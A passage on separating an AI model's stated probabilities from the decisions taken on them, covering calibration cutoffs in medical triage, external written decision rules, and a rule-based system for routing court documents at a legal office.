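Acting coherently on stated probabilities can make decisions worse when the probabilities are wrong. Suppose a missed emergency is nine times as bad as a needless referral, so that patients should be referred when their true risk is above 10 percent. Suppose also that only 10 percent of the patients to whom a model gives 0.40 are emergencies. The right cutoff on this model's scale is then 0.40, but a coherent model would refer everyone above a stated 0.10, including many patients whose true risk is well below 10 percent.

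Most of the models in the triage study were poorly calibrated but ranked patients well. Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the cutoff from cases that local clinicians have reviewed. Like recalibration, this method stops working if the relation between stated risk and outcomes changes.

### Leaving the action to a written rule

The simplest way to separate the probability from the decision is to apply a cutoff outside the model. The model returns only a probability, and a separate written rule uses the cutoff to choose the action. If the question doesn't mention the consequences of each action, they can't influence the probability, and the rule can't choose an action that contradicts it. This prevents both failures in the opening test.

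There is some evidence that applying a decision rule to a model's stated confidence works better than letting the model decide. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering questions even when wrong answers carried a high penalty. Applying the best abstention rule to their stated confidence would have avoided large losses.

Separating probabilities from decisions also has a drawback, because the decision rule can't use information that affects the model's choices but is missing from its stated probability. The diagnosis experiments suggest that the drawback is small for strong models on many tasks and larger for weaker models.

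*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version for routing court documents at a public legal office. The model can return only probabilities, not text, for set questions such as whether a court has granted an injunction or imposed a fine. A written rule then calculates urgency. For example, an injunction means at least level 3, and a deadline in hours means level 4.

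The rule is a fixed, numbered version of the code, so an auditor can rerun any decision and see whether a mistake came from misreading the document or from the rule.

But the system would apply a bad rule as consistently as a good one, and Antunes and colleagues warn that it would do so "faithfully and wrongly". Their formula also multiplies the separate probabilities together, which assumes that the answers are independent. If they aren't, calibrating each answer separately doesn't fix the error. Suppose a document is urgent if it contains an injunction or a fine, and each has a 50 percent chance of appearing. The formula gives a 75 percent chance that the document is urgent. The correct probability is 50 percent if injunctions and fines always occur together, and 100 percent if they never do.

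The probabilities remain the weakest part. Recalibration on invented documents cut the model's calibration error on similar documents from 0.188 to 0.033, but it raised the log loss on one public dataset from 0.123 to 0.232. Antunes and colleagues also cite evidence that short, natural additions to a document can reverse the answers of models of this type, and a written rule would carry such an error into the action.
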